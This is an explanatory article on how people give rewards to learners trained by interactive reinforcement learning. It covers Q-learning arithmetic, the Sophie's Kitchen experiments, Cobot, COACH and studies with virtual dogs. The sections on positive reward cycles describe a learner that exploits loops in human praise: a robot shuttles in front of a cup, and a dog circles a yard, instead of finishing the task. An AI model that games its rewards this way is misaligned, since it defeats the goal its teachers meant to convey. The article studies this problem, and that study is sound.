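# How people change the way they reward a learning machine, and what the machine can show them

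## Training a machine by reward

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person (the teacher) trains a computer program or robot (the learner) by watching it attempt a task and rewarding or punishing what it does. In the simplest set-up, the teacher uses a button or slider to send a number after the learner acts. This number, the human reward, is positive for praise and negative for blame, and the learner adjusts its behaviour to collect more praise. One of the first systems of this kind was Cobot, a software agent whose many users created its reward function together (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021, *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*). Human judgements later became much more widely used with language models, mostly in a narrower form in which a person picks the better of two outputs (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement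 Learning*).

The first researchers to give people such a button mostly connected it to an existing learning method. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that most of those systems treated a person's reward exactly like any other signal from the environment. This raises the questions of how the method assumes people will press the button and whether they press it that way.

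### What one press does

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the learner is in some state, a description of its situation, such as where a robot stands and what it holds. The learner takes one of the actions available in that state, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is its current rule for choosing an action in each state. A good policy yields a lot of reward over the long run, which may mean taking an action that brings no reward now but makes a later reward possible.

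Q-learning, a standard method that dates from 1989, finds such a policy by keeping a table. For every state s and action a, the table holds a Q-value, Q(s,a): the learner's estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking a in s. After each action the program corrects one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available there. The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate, which adds r to the expected future reward, and the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the program corrects in each update. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward. At γ = 0, only immediate reward counts. The learner usually takes the action with the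 highest Q-value, but it occasionally tries another because it has no other way to discover a better one.

Thomaz and colleagues used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. An imaginary robot with the same settings has to leave its dock, drive to a table and pick up a cup. All Q-values start at 0, and the run ends once the robot has the cup, so the state after that has a value of 0. The teacher gives only one reward per run, a 1 when the robot picks up the cup. On the first run, the Q-value of picking up the cup rises from 0 to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. On the second, the same reward adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21, raising it to 0.51. Each further reward closes 30% of the remaining gap to 1.

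Driving to the table earns no reward itself, but on the second run it gains a value of 0.3 × (0.75 × 0.3) = 0.0675 because it leads to a state where an action now has value. On the third run, the action before it gains a small part of that value.

| After run | Leave the dock | Drive to the table | Pick up the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.162 | 0.657 |

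So credit moves back one action per run. The teacher may also see no effect from a reward for some time, because the learner can't change its behaviour in a state until it returns to that state. Thomaz and Breazeal say in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that this delay can be very long.

Not pressing the button can also undo part of the lesson. Suppose the program counts no press as a reward of 0, and the teacher stops pressing after the second run because the robot seems to have got the point. The next pick-up then lowers the Q-value from 0.51 to 0.357, even though the teacher meant "fine, carry on".

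### Three assumptions about reward

The update suits a reward that comes from a fixed piece of software, such as the score in a game. Thomaz and colleagues list three usual properties of such a signal. It refers to the current state or the action just taken. It is stationary, meaning that the same event earns the same reward throughout training. It is also symmetrical, meaning that praise and blame are mirror images. Teachers in their kitchen game departed from all three, and people have ordinary reasons to do so.

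Human reward always arrives late, because a person needs a moment to see what the robot did, judge it and press the button. If the robot has moved on by then, the program raises the wrong entry in its table. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add that the person may mean the reward for one state or for a whole sequence of them. People may also press the button to encourage what the robot should do next. If the robot hesitates and the teacher presses to encourage it towards the cup, the program credits whatever the robot did last, which may have been turning away.

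Feedback is a person's judgement of what the learner has just done, and guidance is a message about what it should do next. An ordinary Q-learner selects an action, carries it out, senses the reward and updates its policy. Thomaz and Breazeal added a step at the start, in which the program checks for guidance and uses it to narrow the choice of the coming action. The program uses feedback only afterwards, in the update. If people have a single button for both kinds of message, the program cannot tell them apart.

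It is even harder for a person to keep the meaning of a reward constant. Suppose the teacher gives 1 the first time the learner picks up a cup, 0.5 the tenth time and 0 the thirtieth. The learner's Q-value for that action falls with the rewards, although the teacher's opinion of the action has not changed. The teacher may expect more from a learner that has improved, in which case the reward depends on the learner's current policy as well as its action. Or the teacher may be bored or have changed tactics.

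The teacher may also still be working out the task. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) gives the example of people who label images or rank demonstrations before they fully understand the instructions. The paper presents evidence that it is harmful for a program to treat such people as unchanging. It also reports that, in several domains, demonstrators who were still learning gave the program more information than those whose behaviour had settled, because the changes in their behaviour helped distinguish between goals that steady behaviour could not. The paper studies programs that infer a goal from what somebody does, so its findings apply to a reward button only by analogy, but they are a reason not to dismiss every change in a teacher as noise.

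The update applies the same formula to +1 and −1, but people may not treat the two alike, perhaps because they find it unkind to scold or believe that praise keeps a pupil going. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Thomaz and Breazeal with finding a bias towards praise, which Knox and Stone later confirmed. One drawback of this bias, according to the paper, is that a learner that receives rewards from both a person and its environment comes to favour the person's.

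The bias towards praise does not appear in every study. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues had 39 people judge single moves by virtual dogs on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The average judgement was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But each person saw 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move, good and bad, so nobody had to keep a single struggling learner going. The bias may therefore come more from teaching one learner over time than from how people use a scale.

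### Reward as a message

All of this rests on a more basic assumption, that reward is a quantity to accumulate. Suppose a teacher sends the imaginary robot 1 every time it drives to the table, 1 when it picks up the cup, and 0 when it rolls back to where it came from. A human pupil would easily understand what the teacher wanted. But at the table, picking up the cup earns 1 and ends the run, while rolling back earns nothing immediately but lets the robot drive forward for another 1, and it can repeat this forever. With γ = 0.75, going back and forth forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.75²), or about 2.29, from the moment the robot is ready to drive forward, and so 0.75 × 2.29, or about 1.71, from the table. Since 1.71 is more than 1, a learner that maximises reward will never pick up the cup.

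Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle and use it to distinguish two ways of teaching. A teacher who thinks of rewards as incentives would avoid creating the loop, or remove it once the learner began to exploit it, while one who thinks of rewards as meaning "that was right" would see nothing wrong with it. Their participants readily created such loops, which fits the second way of teaching.

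### The teacher's mental model

Which kind of reward makes sense depends on how the teacher thinks the learner works. A mental model is the teacher's picture of what the learner knows and how it learns, and a mental model mismatch is the gap between that picture and how the learner really works. The teacher of the shuttling robot has a mismatch because they think the robot interprets praise, when it actually adds the praise up.

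In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to infer people's mental models from their successes and failures. They recruited 791 people online to train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. Each dog had to learn to walk home from every tile, but it always started on the tile next to the door, so the teacher had to get it to walk away from home before rewarding it for coming back. Teachers used a slider to give any reward from −1 to 1, and training stopped after 40 steps.

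The dogs learned in different ways, and participants did not know which type they had. Chuang and colleagues proved that a perfect teacher who knows the update rule can train all the Q-learning dogs equally fast, in an average of 11 steps in this task. People were much less successful with some types than others. Among Q-learning dogs with a high learning rate (α = 0.9), they trained about half of those that ignored future reward (γ = 0; 47% and 51% in two versions of the display), but only 25% and 22% of those that gave it heavy weight (γ = 0.9). They also succeeded only 26% to 33% of the time with two other types, which ignored future reward but summed or averaged all the rewards they had received, so that the latest one did not dominate. Chuang and colleagues conclude that human teachers assume a learner is predictable, responds strongly to the latest reward and does not look ahead.

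This interpretation is reasonable but indirect, because the beliefs are inferred from success rates. The proof also assumes a perfect teacher who can send any number, while the participants' slider stopped at 1. A far-sighted dog may therefore sometimes have needed more punishment than the slider allowed, whatever the teacher believed about the dog.

### Signals from the learner

A teacher has to guess less with a human pupil, who may frown when an explanation fails or glance at the wrong column of figures before writing anything down. The teacher can then step in. A Q-learner shows only its actions. A transparency signal is anything a learner does to show its teacher what it knows, doubts or intends. Thomaz and Breazeal chose gesture, gaze and hesitation as candidate signals, based on research on early child development.

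A full table of Q-values would be hard for a teacher to read. Even the small kitchen simulation of 2006 had around 10,000 states with two to seven actions in each, which makes at least 20,000 numbers. Metz and colleagues, who hold that effective teaching requires the learner to communicate back, describe a trade-off in which an accurate account of the machine's workings is hard to understand, and making it easier to understand means leaving things out. Anyone can understand a glance from the machine, but it conveys very little. Such signals also have to be programmed. Unlike a confused child, a robot frowns because a designer has tied the frown to some number inside the program, so the frown is only as informative as that number.

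Such signals are meant to correct the teacher's mental model, so that the teacher rewards better and the learner ends up knowing more. Each of these effects needs its own evidence.

1. **Teachers change how they reward as training goes on.** A log of the rewards can establish this. Chuang and colleagues took each participant's rewards for each move, shuffled their order and fed them to 1,000 simulated dogs. None learned the task, so the order in which people gave their rewards mattered.
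2. **They change because their mental model of the learner changes.** A log cannot establish this. Teachers also get tired, and some tasks call for different rewards at different stages, as the dog task did. An experimenter has to measure what teachers believe, or alter the belief and leave everything else alone.
3. **Transparency signals improve the teaching.** The test is to compare teachers who see the signal with teachers who do not, and to look at the rewards themselves: whether they come at better moments, say, or go to the right actions more often.
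4. **The learner then learns more.** Only a test of the learner can show this, because a teacher can become more attentive and more generous while the robot goes on shuttling back and forth in front of the cup.

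## The kitchen game in which teachers changed their rewards

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal built a computer game, Sophie's Kitchen, to see what people do when they can teach only with a reward slider. As far as the researchers knew in 2006, nobody had reported such a study. In the game, a virtual robot named Sophie has to learn to bake a cake.

### The task and the slider

Sophie stands in the middle of a kitchen, with a shelf, a table and an oven around it. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down or use it on another object, and can hold only one object at a time. To bake the cake, it must put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz's doctoral thesis gives one correct sequence of 28 actions. Many other sequences would work,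 but the kitchen has around 10,000 possible states, so Sophie is unlikely to find one quickly by chance.

The game itself supplied some rewards. If Sophie put the eggs or the spoon in the oven, the word "Disaster" flashed on the screen, the program sent a reward of −1 and the kitchen returned to its starting state. A finished cake brought an automatic positive message and the same reset. Every other state carried a penalty of −0.04, which favoured short routes.

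In practice, Sophie needed somebody to reward the steps along the way, because the automatic reward for a finished cake would have taught it very slowly. Credit moves back only one action per run, so it would take 28 successful runs along the same route to reach the first action. A discount factor of 0.75 also shrinks a reward of 1 at the end to 0.75²⁷, or about 0.0004, at the beginning, ignoring the small step penalty. Sophie chose at random among actions whose Q-values were within a set margin of the highest, so a difference that small may not have affected its choice.

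The teacher gave rewards with the mouse. Dragging up drew a green bar for praise, dragging down drew a red bar for blame, and letting go sent the reward as a number between −1 and 1. Sophie kept acting while the teacher did this. If a teacher sent several rewards during one cycle of the program, the learner used only the last.

Teachers could also click on an object to attach a reward to it. The instructions described this as a way of telling Sophie "this is what I'm talking about", but the program ignored which object the teacher chose and treated the reward like any other. The researchers had included the option only to see what people would try to communicate with it.

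They recruited 18 people by email from the MIT campus, who rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7 (standard deviation 2.3). They trained Sophie for as long as they liked, typically about half an hour, and earned $5 to $10 depending on how much of the cake it could then bake alone. Seventeen of them succeeded. According to *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's own summary of the project, their strategies greatly affected how long this took. A software error interrupted four sessions on the first day, so some of the analysis covers only the 13 people who completed the task. The researchers included the interrupted sessions when they analysed overall reward behaviour.

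### Why the researchers expected teachers to tire

Thomaz and colleagues expected people to send fewer rewards as they got used to the game. They based this on Cobot, a chat agent that its users trained together. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes how Cobot worked in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people talked and acted in virtual rooms. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as suggesting a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Users could type a command to reward or punish it. Hugs and spanks, which users already gave one another, counted as weaker rewards and punishments.

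Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of them gave 20 or fewer rewards and punishments. Only 15 gave 50 or more.

The average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues also averaged the amount of feedback, ignoring its sign, and found that it fell too, so users were not simply switching from praise to punishment. Feedback fell even though Cobot was learning. Its most active teacher, User M, responded to 594 actions and clearly liked "roll calls", a local word game in which one user announces a feeling and everybody who shares it joins in. Cobot learned to choose a roll call for this user with probability 0.99, but User M still gave less and less feedback.

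Isbell and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. Users valued novelty, so a feature that delighted them at first could later bore or irritate them. And once Cobot behaved as they wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. Boredom is a form of fatigue, but the satisfied users changed their reward strategy because Cobot had improved.

### Rewards went up

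Sophie's teachers did the opposite. Thomaz and colleagues divided each session into four equal stretches of time and found that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three. By the third quarter, many people were sending about one reward per action, and some were sending more. The extra rewards had no effect on the learner, which used only the latest reward in each cycle. Over whole sessions, people sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between people.

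The two results may not conflict. Cobot's users were unpaid, had no target to reach and could stop taking part at any time over five months, whereas Sophie's teachers had a clear goal, a short session and a payment that depended on the result. Satisfied Cobot users also stayed in the room after they stopped responding, while satisfied kitchen teachers pressed "Finish", which ended both the session and the log. The log may therefore contain little of the period in which rewards would have dropped. Thomaz and colleagues also report the trend only for the first three quarters, and a late drop would be most likely in the fourth.

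The researchers' explanation is that the teachers' mental model changed. In interviews, participants said they realised at some point that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie did not react immediately, and then gave more of it. Many described Sophie as a "stage" learner that seemed to make large improvements all at once.

A Q-learner does look like this from the outside. Suppose that on the first run Sophie picks up the bowl, turns to the table and puts the bowl down, and the teacher praises all three actions. The program raises three entries in its table, but Sophie has moved on from the states they belong to, so the teacher sees no difference. Sophie then wanders for several minutes and puts the eggs in the oven, which resets the kitchen. Now Sophie repeats the three praised actions without any detours, and the teacher sees the effect of all three rewards within seconds. The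 table changes a little at every step, but the behaviour improves in jumps, mostly after a restart.

A teacher who has watched this happen once has good reason to reward more. The interviews are the best evidence that people reasoned this way. According to Thomaz's thesis, the experimenter invited comments without asking particular questions, so people were not led to this reasoning. But Thomaz and colleagues say only that "many" people made the remark, and everyone was looking back after the session. Participants also completed a questionnaire about, among other things, whether they understood what Sophie was trying to do and whether it needed them less over time. This came closer to measuring a mental model, but people filled it in only once, at the end, so it could not show when a belief had changed. The researchers report only the answers about experience with machine learning. Given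 those ratings, some participants may already have known how such a learner works.

### A teacher who never changes

There is a more basic problem with the rising ratio, which is that Sophie was getting better while it rose. Imagine a teacher who praises 90% of good actions and punishes 40% of bad ones, from the first minute to the last. Early on, when 40% of Sophie's actions are good, this teacher sends

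0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60 rewards per action.

Later, when 80% of Sophie's actions are good, the figure is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

The ratio has gone up by a third, although the teacher has followed the same rule throughout. Like the real teachers, the invented teacher gives more praise than blame from the start, since 60% of the early rewards are positive.

So the rise does not by itself show that anyone changed their reward strategy, or why. Comparing the rewards a person gave for the same action in the same situation early and late in the session would help. The game logged every state, action and reward, but Thomaz and colleagues report only the overall ratio. They also had no comparison group. To separate the effects of the teacher's beliefs from those of the learner's progress, an experimenter has to control how well the learner performs, as later researchers did with virtual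 dogs.

### Why early rewards count for more

If teachers did wait for signs of progress before they rewarded more, their rewards came when they were less useful. Thomaz and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning benefits more from early rewards than from later ones. At the start, all the actions available to Sophie have much the same Q-value, so it picks among them at random. A single reward of 1 for picking up the bowl breaks the tie and can save time on every later run. Each repeat of the reward has less effect. If nothing of value follows the action, the first reward raises its Q-value by 0.3 and the tenth by only 0.012.

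This is a mental model mismatch that makes teaching less effective. A new teacher who sees no reaction to a reward may conclude that rewards hardly matter, just when they matter most. By the time the robot's progress convinces the teacher otherwise, much of the benefit is gone.

Later rewards still helped. A teacher who stopped giving rewards would undo part of the earlier teaching, and the penalty of 0.04 per step would add to the loss, unless the steps after the rewarded action had already gained enough value to keep its Q-value from falling. Teachers therefore had a reason to keep rewarding a lesson that Sophie seemed to have learned, but not to reward it more often than before.

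### Rewards attached to objects

Thomaz and colleagues compared the first and last quarters of training. Many people had tried attaching rewards to single objects early on but did so much less, or not at all, by the end, while the overall rate of reward rose. In the interviews, several said that these object rewards "did not seem to be working". They were right, since an object reward had exactly the same effect as a general one.

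This is better evidence for a change in mental model than the rising ratio. A bored teacher would give fewer rewards of every kind, and Sophie's progress gave people no obvious reason to stop using one kind while they sent more of the other. The teachers' own explanation also matches how the program worked. Convenience might still explain part of the drop, because aiming at a particular object takes more care than clicking anywhere in the kitchen. A version of the game in which object rewards worked could have tested this. If people had kept using them there, the likely cause of the decline would have been that object rewards had no effect in the original game.

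The instructions described every message as feedback, but many participants told the interviewer that they had used object rewards, or tried to, to point out what Sophie should use next. Eight of the 18 people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object that Sophie had last used.

Thomaz and colleagues looked for rewards that could hardly be feedback. They chose rewards given to the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf and Sophie was facing it. A reward for flour on the shelf might be praise for tidying up, since some people had Sophie put things away after use. But no sensible way of baking the cake involves returning an empty bowl or tray to the shelf, so a reward for either one there must mean "pick this up". Fifteen of the 18 participants gave at least one such reward.

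The learner could not use the hint because the program credited every reward to the action just taken. When a teacher sent praise for the tray just after Sophie had turned to the shelf, Sophie became more likely to repeat the turn but no more likely to pick up the tray.

The researchers gave guidance its own mouse button in the next version of the game. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) describes a later solution, a learning program that lets people praise or blame Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot, for an action it intends to take as well as for one it has taken. The robot can then learn to avoid a catastrophe without first causing one.

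### Praise, and punishment that seemed to do nothing

On average, 69.8% of a teacher's rewards were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against what Thomaz and colleagues first suspected, that Sophie had earned more praise as it improved.

The researchers suggest two other causes. People may treat Sophie as a pupil who needs encouragement, and some participants said they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on punishment because Sophie seemed to ignore it. A Q-learner reacts no faster to praise than to punishment, but the teacher is more likely to notice the delay after a punishment, when Sophie carries on and appears not to have noticed, than after praise, when carrying on is what the teacher wants. If so, people dropped punishments for the same reason they dropped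 object rewards.

The early preference for praise does not rule this out, because a quarter of a half-hour session lasts seven or eight minutes, which is long enough for a teacher to try punishing Sophie a few times and conclude that it doesn't work.

To test the first idea, the researchers planned a version of the game with a separate channel for encouragement, so that a teacher could distinguish "That was good!", a judgement of one action, from "Doing good Sophie!", which is meant to keep the learner going. In the version that Thomaz and Breazeal describe, the program treated both messages as ordinary rewards, so the new channel changed only what people could express. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing Thomaz and Breazeal's journal paper *Teachable Robots* (2008), reports that players who could direct a reward at the robot itself gave praise and punishment in more equal amounts.

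One would expect this if some of the praise in the original game was encouragement that people had no other way to give. People may not have become stricter. They could have praised Sophie as much as before but moved their encouragement to the new channel, which would leave the remaining feedback more balanced. MacQuarrie reports the direction of the effect but not its size.

The second idea led to a learner that reacts to punishment. Thomaz and Breazeal programmed Sophie to reverse its last action, where possible, after any reward below −0.25, a response they called UNDO. If Sophie had turned left, it turned right, and if it had picked up an object, it put it down. It could not reverse the use of one object on another, because eggs, for example, cannot be taken back out of batter. The program still lowered the Q-value of the punished action in the usual way.

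They reasoned that praise tells the learner that an action was good, while blame tells it that an action was bad and that it should now do something to correct it. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback for a Social Learning Agent* (2007), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal likewise describe negative feedback as being about both the past and what the learner should do next. They also applied the idea to a physical robot, Leonardo. When a teacher told Leonardo that it had performed a task wrongly, it waited for the teacher to lead it through the rest instead of going back a step.

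For the UNDO test, 97 people recruited through MIT mailing lists and the classified-advertising site Craigslist played online. The researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of the game. They shortened the task by removing the spoon and the bowl, so Sophie only had to put the tray on the table, add eggs and flour, and put the tray in the oven. Training took 5 to 15 minutes, and each player received three entries in a raffle for $100.

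| Average per player | Ordinary Sophie | Sophie with UNDO | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 6.94 | 4.37 | −37% | < 0.001 |
| Failed runs before the first cake | 6.40 | 3.87 | −40% | < 0.001 |
| Actions before the first cake | 208.86 | 164.93 | −21% | 0.01 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | −13% | 0.01 |
| Actions in the whole training | 255.68 | 224.2 | −12% | 0.095 |

The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which test for a difference only in the predicted direction. Even by this lenient standard, the reduction in total actions is not statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The drop in failures is much clearer, and UNDO could produce it by changing what Sophie does after a punishment. For example, if Sophie picks up the eggs and turns to the oven, and the teacher punishes the turn, an ordinary Sophie is still facing the oven with the eggs in its hand, and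 one of the few things it can do next is put them in, whereas a Sophie with UNDO turns away.

UNDO also removes some of the delay that made Sophie look like a "stage" learner. Reversing the action returns Sophie directly to the state where it made the mistake, now with a lower Q-value for that action. The teacher can see the punishment take effect in a couple of steps instead of waiting for the next run.

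But the test does not show how much of the benefit came through the teacher. The reversal alone would keep Sophie out of trouble even if people punished as before. To tell whether they had held back because punishment seemed useless, we would need to know whether they punished more once it visibly worked. The results in Thomaz's thesis cover Sophie's learning, not the balance of praise and blame. MacQuarrie reports that UNDO helped participants feel that Sophie was not ignoring their negative rewards. This supports the idea that punishment had seemed useless to them, but leaves open whether they changed their teaching.

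## Virtual dogs and rewards that depend on the learner's progress

The kitchen game did not show whether teachers change their rule for rewarding or apply a fixed rule to an improving learner. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) separated these two possibilities by having people judge the same action from virtual dogs with different histories.

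### The same detour from three dogs

They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, but do not report how many. Each person had to train a dog on a grid of tiles to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The instructions said that the dog had already had some training and was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the examples they gave, a bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

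After every step, the person moved a slider that started at "Do Nothing". One end stood for scolding and a mild electric shock, the other for praise and treats, and the researchers scored the answers from −50 to 50. Training consisted of three scripted runs. The dog behaved according to its label in the first two, but in the third every dog took the "alright" dog's detour. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the rewards for the first step of the third run, which was the same in every group.

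| Dog's behaviour on the first two runs | Mean reward | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the step if their dog had been bad and punish it otherwise. The bad-dog group differed significantly from both other groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ detectably from each other.

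This is policy-dependent feedback, because the value of the feedback for the same action changes with how well the learner currently behaves. But the researchers changed only one part of the teacher's mental model, what the dog currently does, and didn't ask people how they thought the dog learned. People had also watched two runs by then, so those with a bad dog may have been relieved to see the detour after two walks through the green, without forming any view of the dog's ability. An experiment that gave people the label without the runs could test this.

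Not everybody rewarded improvement. In the bad-dog group the mean is well below the median, so some people must have punished the step quite hard, perhaps because they compared it with the route they had to teach rather than with the dog's earlier behavior.

### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people judge an action against what the learner usually achieves. Reinforcement learning already has a quantity for this, called the advantage:

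A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the Q-value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. V(s) is what the learner gets on average from s under that policy. It equals the average of the Q-values of the available actions, weighted by how often the learner chooses each.

Suppose an action is worth 5. Its advantage is 5 − 3 = +2 for a learner that usually gets 3, and 5 − 6 = −1 for a learner that usually gets 6. A teacher who follows the formula praises the first learner and blames the second for the same action.

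The formula also describes how praise fades as one learner improves. Suppose the imaginary robot at the table can either grasp the cup round the middle, which is worth 5, or nudge it, which is worth 1, and the run ends either way. While the robot does each half the time, V is 3 and grasping earns +2. Once it grasps the cup 90% of the time, V is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 and grasping earns only +0.4. When it always grasps the cup, grasping earns 0. If the robot then learns to lift the cup by the handle, which is worth 6, and does so every time, going back to the old grasp earns −1.

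MacGlashan and colleagues wanted a formula with these properties because each corresponds to a reward strategy they consider useful. A teacher who gives less praise as the learner adopts an action has less work to do and doesn't need to announce when training is over. Larger rewards for larger improvements direct the learner to what matters most. A teacher who praises a mediocre action while it is still an improvement, and punishes it later, can always point the learner toward something better, even when the learner is nowhere near the goal.

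However, the feedback people gave to their own virtual dogs only partly fits the formula. When a dog that always takes the detour takes it again, it does no better or worse than usual, so the advantage is 0, but people gave it an average of −18.3. The good dog's lapse should have brought the harshest punishment, but it did not. People may have judged all the dogs by the route they had to teach and made an exception for one that had just improved. Or they may have lost patience with an alright dog that took the same detour for the third time despite their feedback. In both cases the feedback depends on the learner's behaviour, but it is not an advantage.

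### How COACH uses the reward

The researchers built a learning algorithm on this idea, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. Unlike a Q-learner, COACH keeps no table of estimates. It uses the human reward as a ready-made measure of the advantage and adjusts the policy directly. The policy consists of a set of adjustable numbers, written θ, that determine the probability π(s,a) of taking action a in state s. One round of learning has five steps:

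1. The program draws an action at random according to the current probabilities.
2. The teacher watches the action and sends a reward f.
3. The program calculates the gradient ∇π(s,a), the direction in which a small change to θ would raise the probability of that action fastest.
4. It divides the gradient by π(s,a). This gives rare actions a larger push, which makes up for the fact that the learner seldom tries them.
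5. It multiplies the result by f and by a learning rate α, and adds it to θ.

In one line, the change to θ is α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a).

For the robot that either grasps or nudges the cup, a single number θ is enough, with the probability of grasping set to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the robot is equally likely to do either. The gradient of the probability of grasping is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and dividing it by that probability, 0.5, gives 0.5. If the robot grasps the cup, the teacher sends +2. With α = 0.5, θ rises by 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of grasping rises to about 62%. If the robot nudges the cup instead, the advantage is 1 − 3 = −2, and the gradient divided by the probability is −0.5. θ then changes by 0.5 × (−2) × (−0.5) = +0.5, so in this example blame for nudging teaches the robot as much as praise for grasping.

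A reward of 0 changes nothing, so the learner does not unlearn part of the lesson when the teacher stops giving feedback, whereas a Q-learner can.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that the update converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This holds if the learner meets each state as often as its current policy would lead it there, and if the teacher's rewards meet a second condition. Single rewards may be wrong, but on average they must equal Q(s,a) under the current policy minus some amount that may depend on the state but not on the action. The advantage, which subtracts V(s), meets this condition, and so does Q(s,a) itself.

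Real teachers would find this hard. They would have to know the learner's policy, which they can only estimate by watching, and take into account all the later consequences of each action. Their errors must also not favour particular actions. A teacher who is equally generous about everything the robot does at the table does no harm, but one who is more generous when it nudges the cup, because they enjoy seeing that, will mislead it.

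To use COACH on robots, the researchers made it credit each reward to what the robot was doing a few steps earlier, because people react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. They also added an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, so that one reward can strengthen the whole sequence that led up to it. A co-author then used a game controller to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. TAMER, an earlier system that learns to predict the teacher's reward, learned three of the five from the same kind of training and tended to forget what it had learned before. But the co-author knew how COACH worked and used the reward strategies it was designed for, so the trial does not show how well COACH would do with ordinary teachers.

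*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to learn from raw pixels in Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can perform below its best whether teachers judge actions against a target policy, send ordinary rewards or send the advantage, which is the feedback it was meant for. The 2017 convergence result covers only the simple update, without the eligibility trace. Shah and colleagues proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three kinds of feedback.

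### Praise for going in circles

A learner that simply adds up its rewards has a different problem with human teachers. The imaginary robot that shuttled back and forth in front of the cup kept earning rewards because its teacher never punished it for rolling back. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task in which the learner can end up going in circles even if the teacher punishes every wrong step.

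The task takes place in a yard of nine tiles, three by three. A dog starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the house in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden that the dog must stay out of. The correct route is up, up, right, right. Suppose the teacher gives 0.5 for every good step, including a step out of the garden and back onto the path, and −0.5 for every bad one. The dog can then do this:

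| Step | Reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Up, along the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up, to the corner | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right, to the tile next to the house | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Down, into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Down, still in the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left, back to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog is back where it began, with a net reward of 1, and can set off again. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling forever is worth 2.04 from the start, while walking home and collecting 0.5 for each of the four steps is worth 1.72. If the teacher doubles the reward at the door to 1, walking home is worth 2.08, but skipping the two bottom tiles and circling through the other four is worth 2.88. Without discounting, as Chuang and colleagues point out, a learner can collect unlimited reward from such a loop.

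Real teachers created this loop in the experiment in which 39 people judged single moves by 24 different dogs. Their rewards for the six steps added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39. In their fuller 2019 report of the experiment, Ho and colleagues added that 35 of the 39 said, when asked, that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to nothing at all.

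About 40% of the teachers (15 people) mostly praised right steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house. This creates an even easier loop, because the dog only has to walk back and forth. Most of these 16 had correctly written beforehand that the dog should go to the house. They may have wanted to teach it to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

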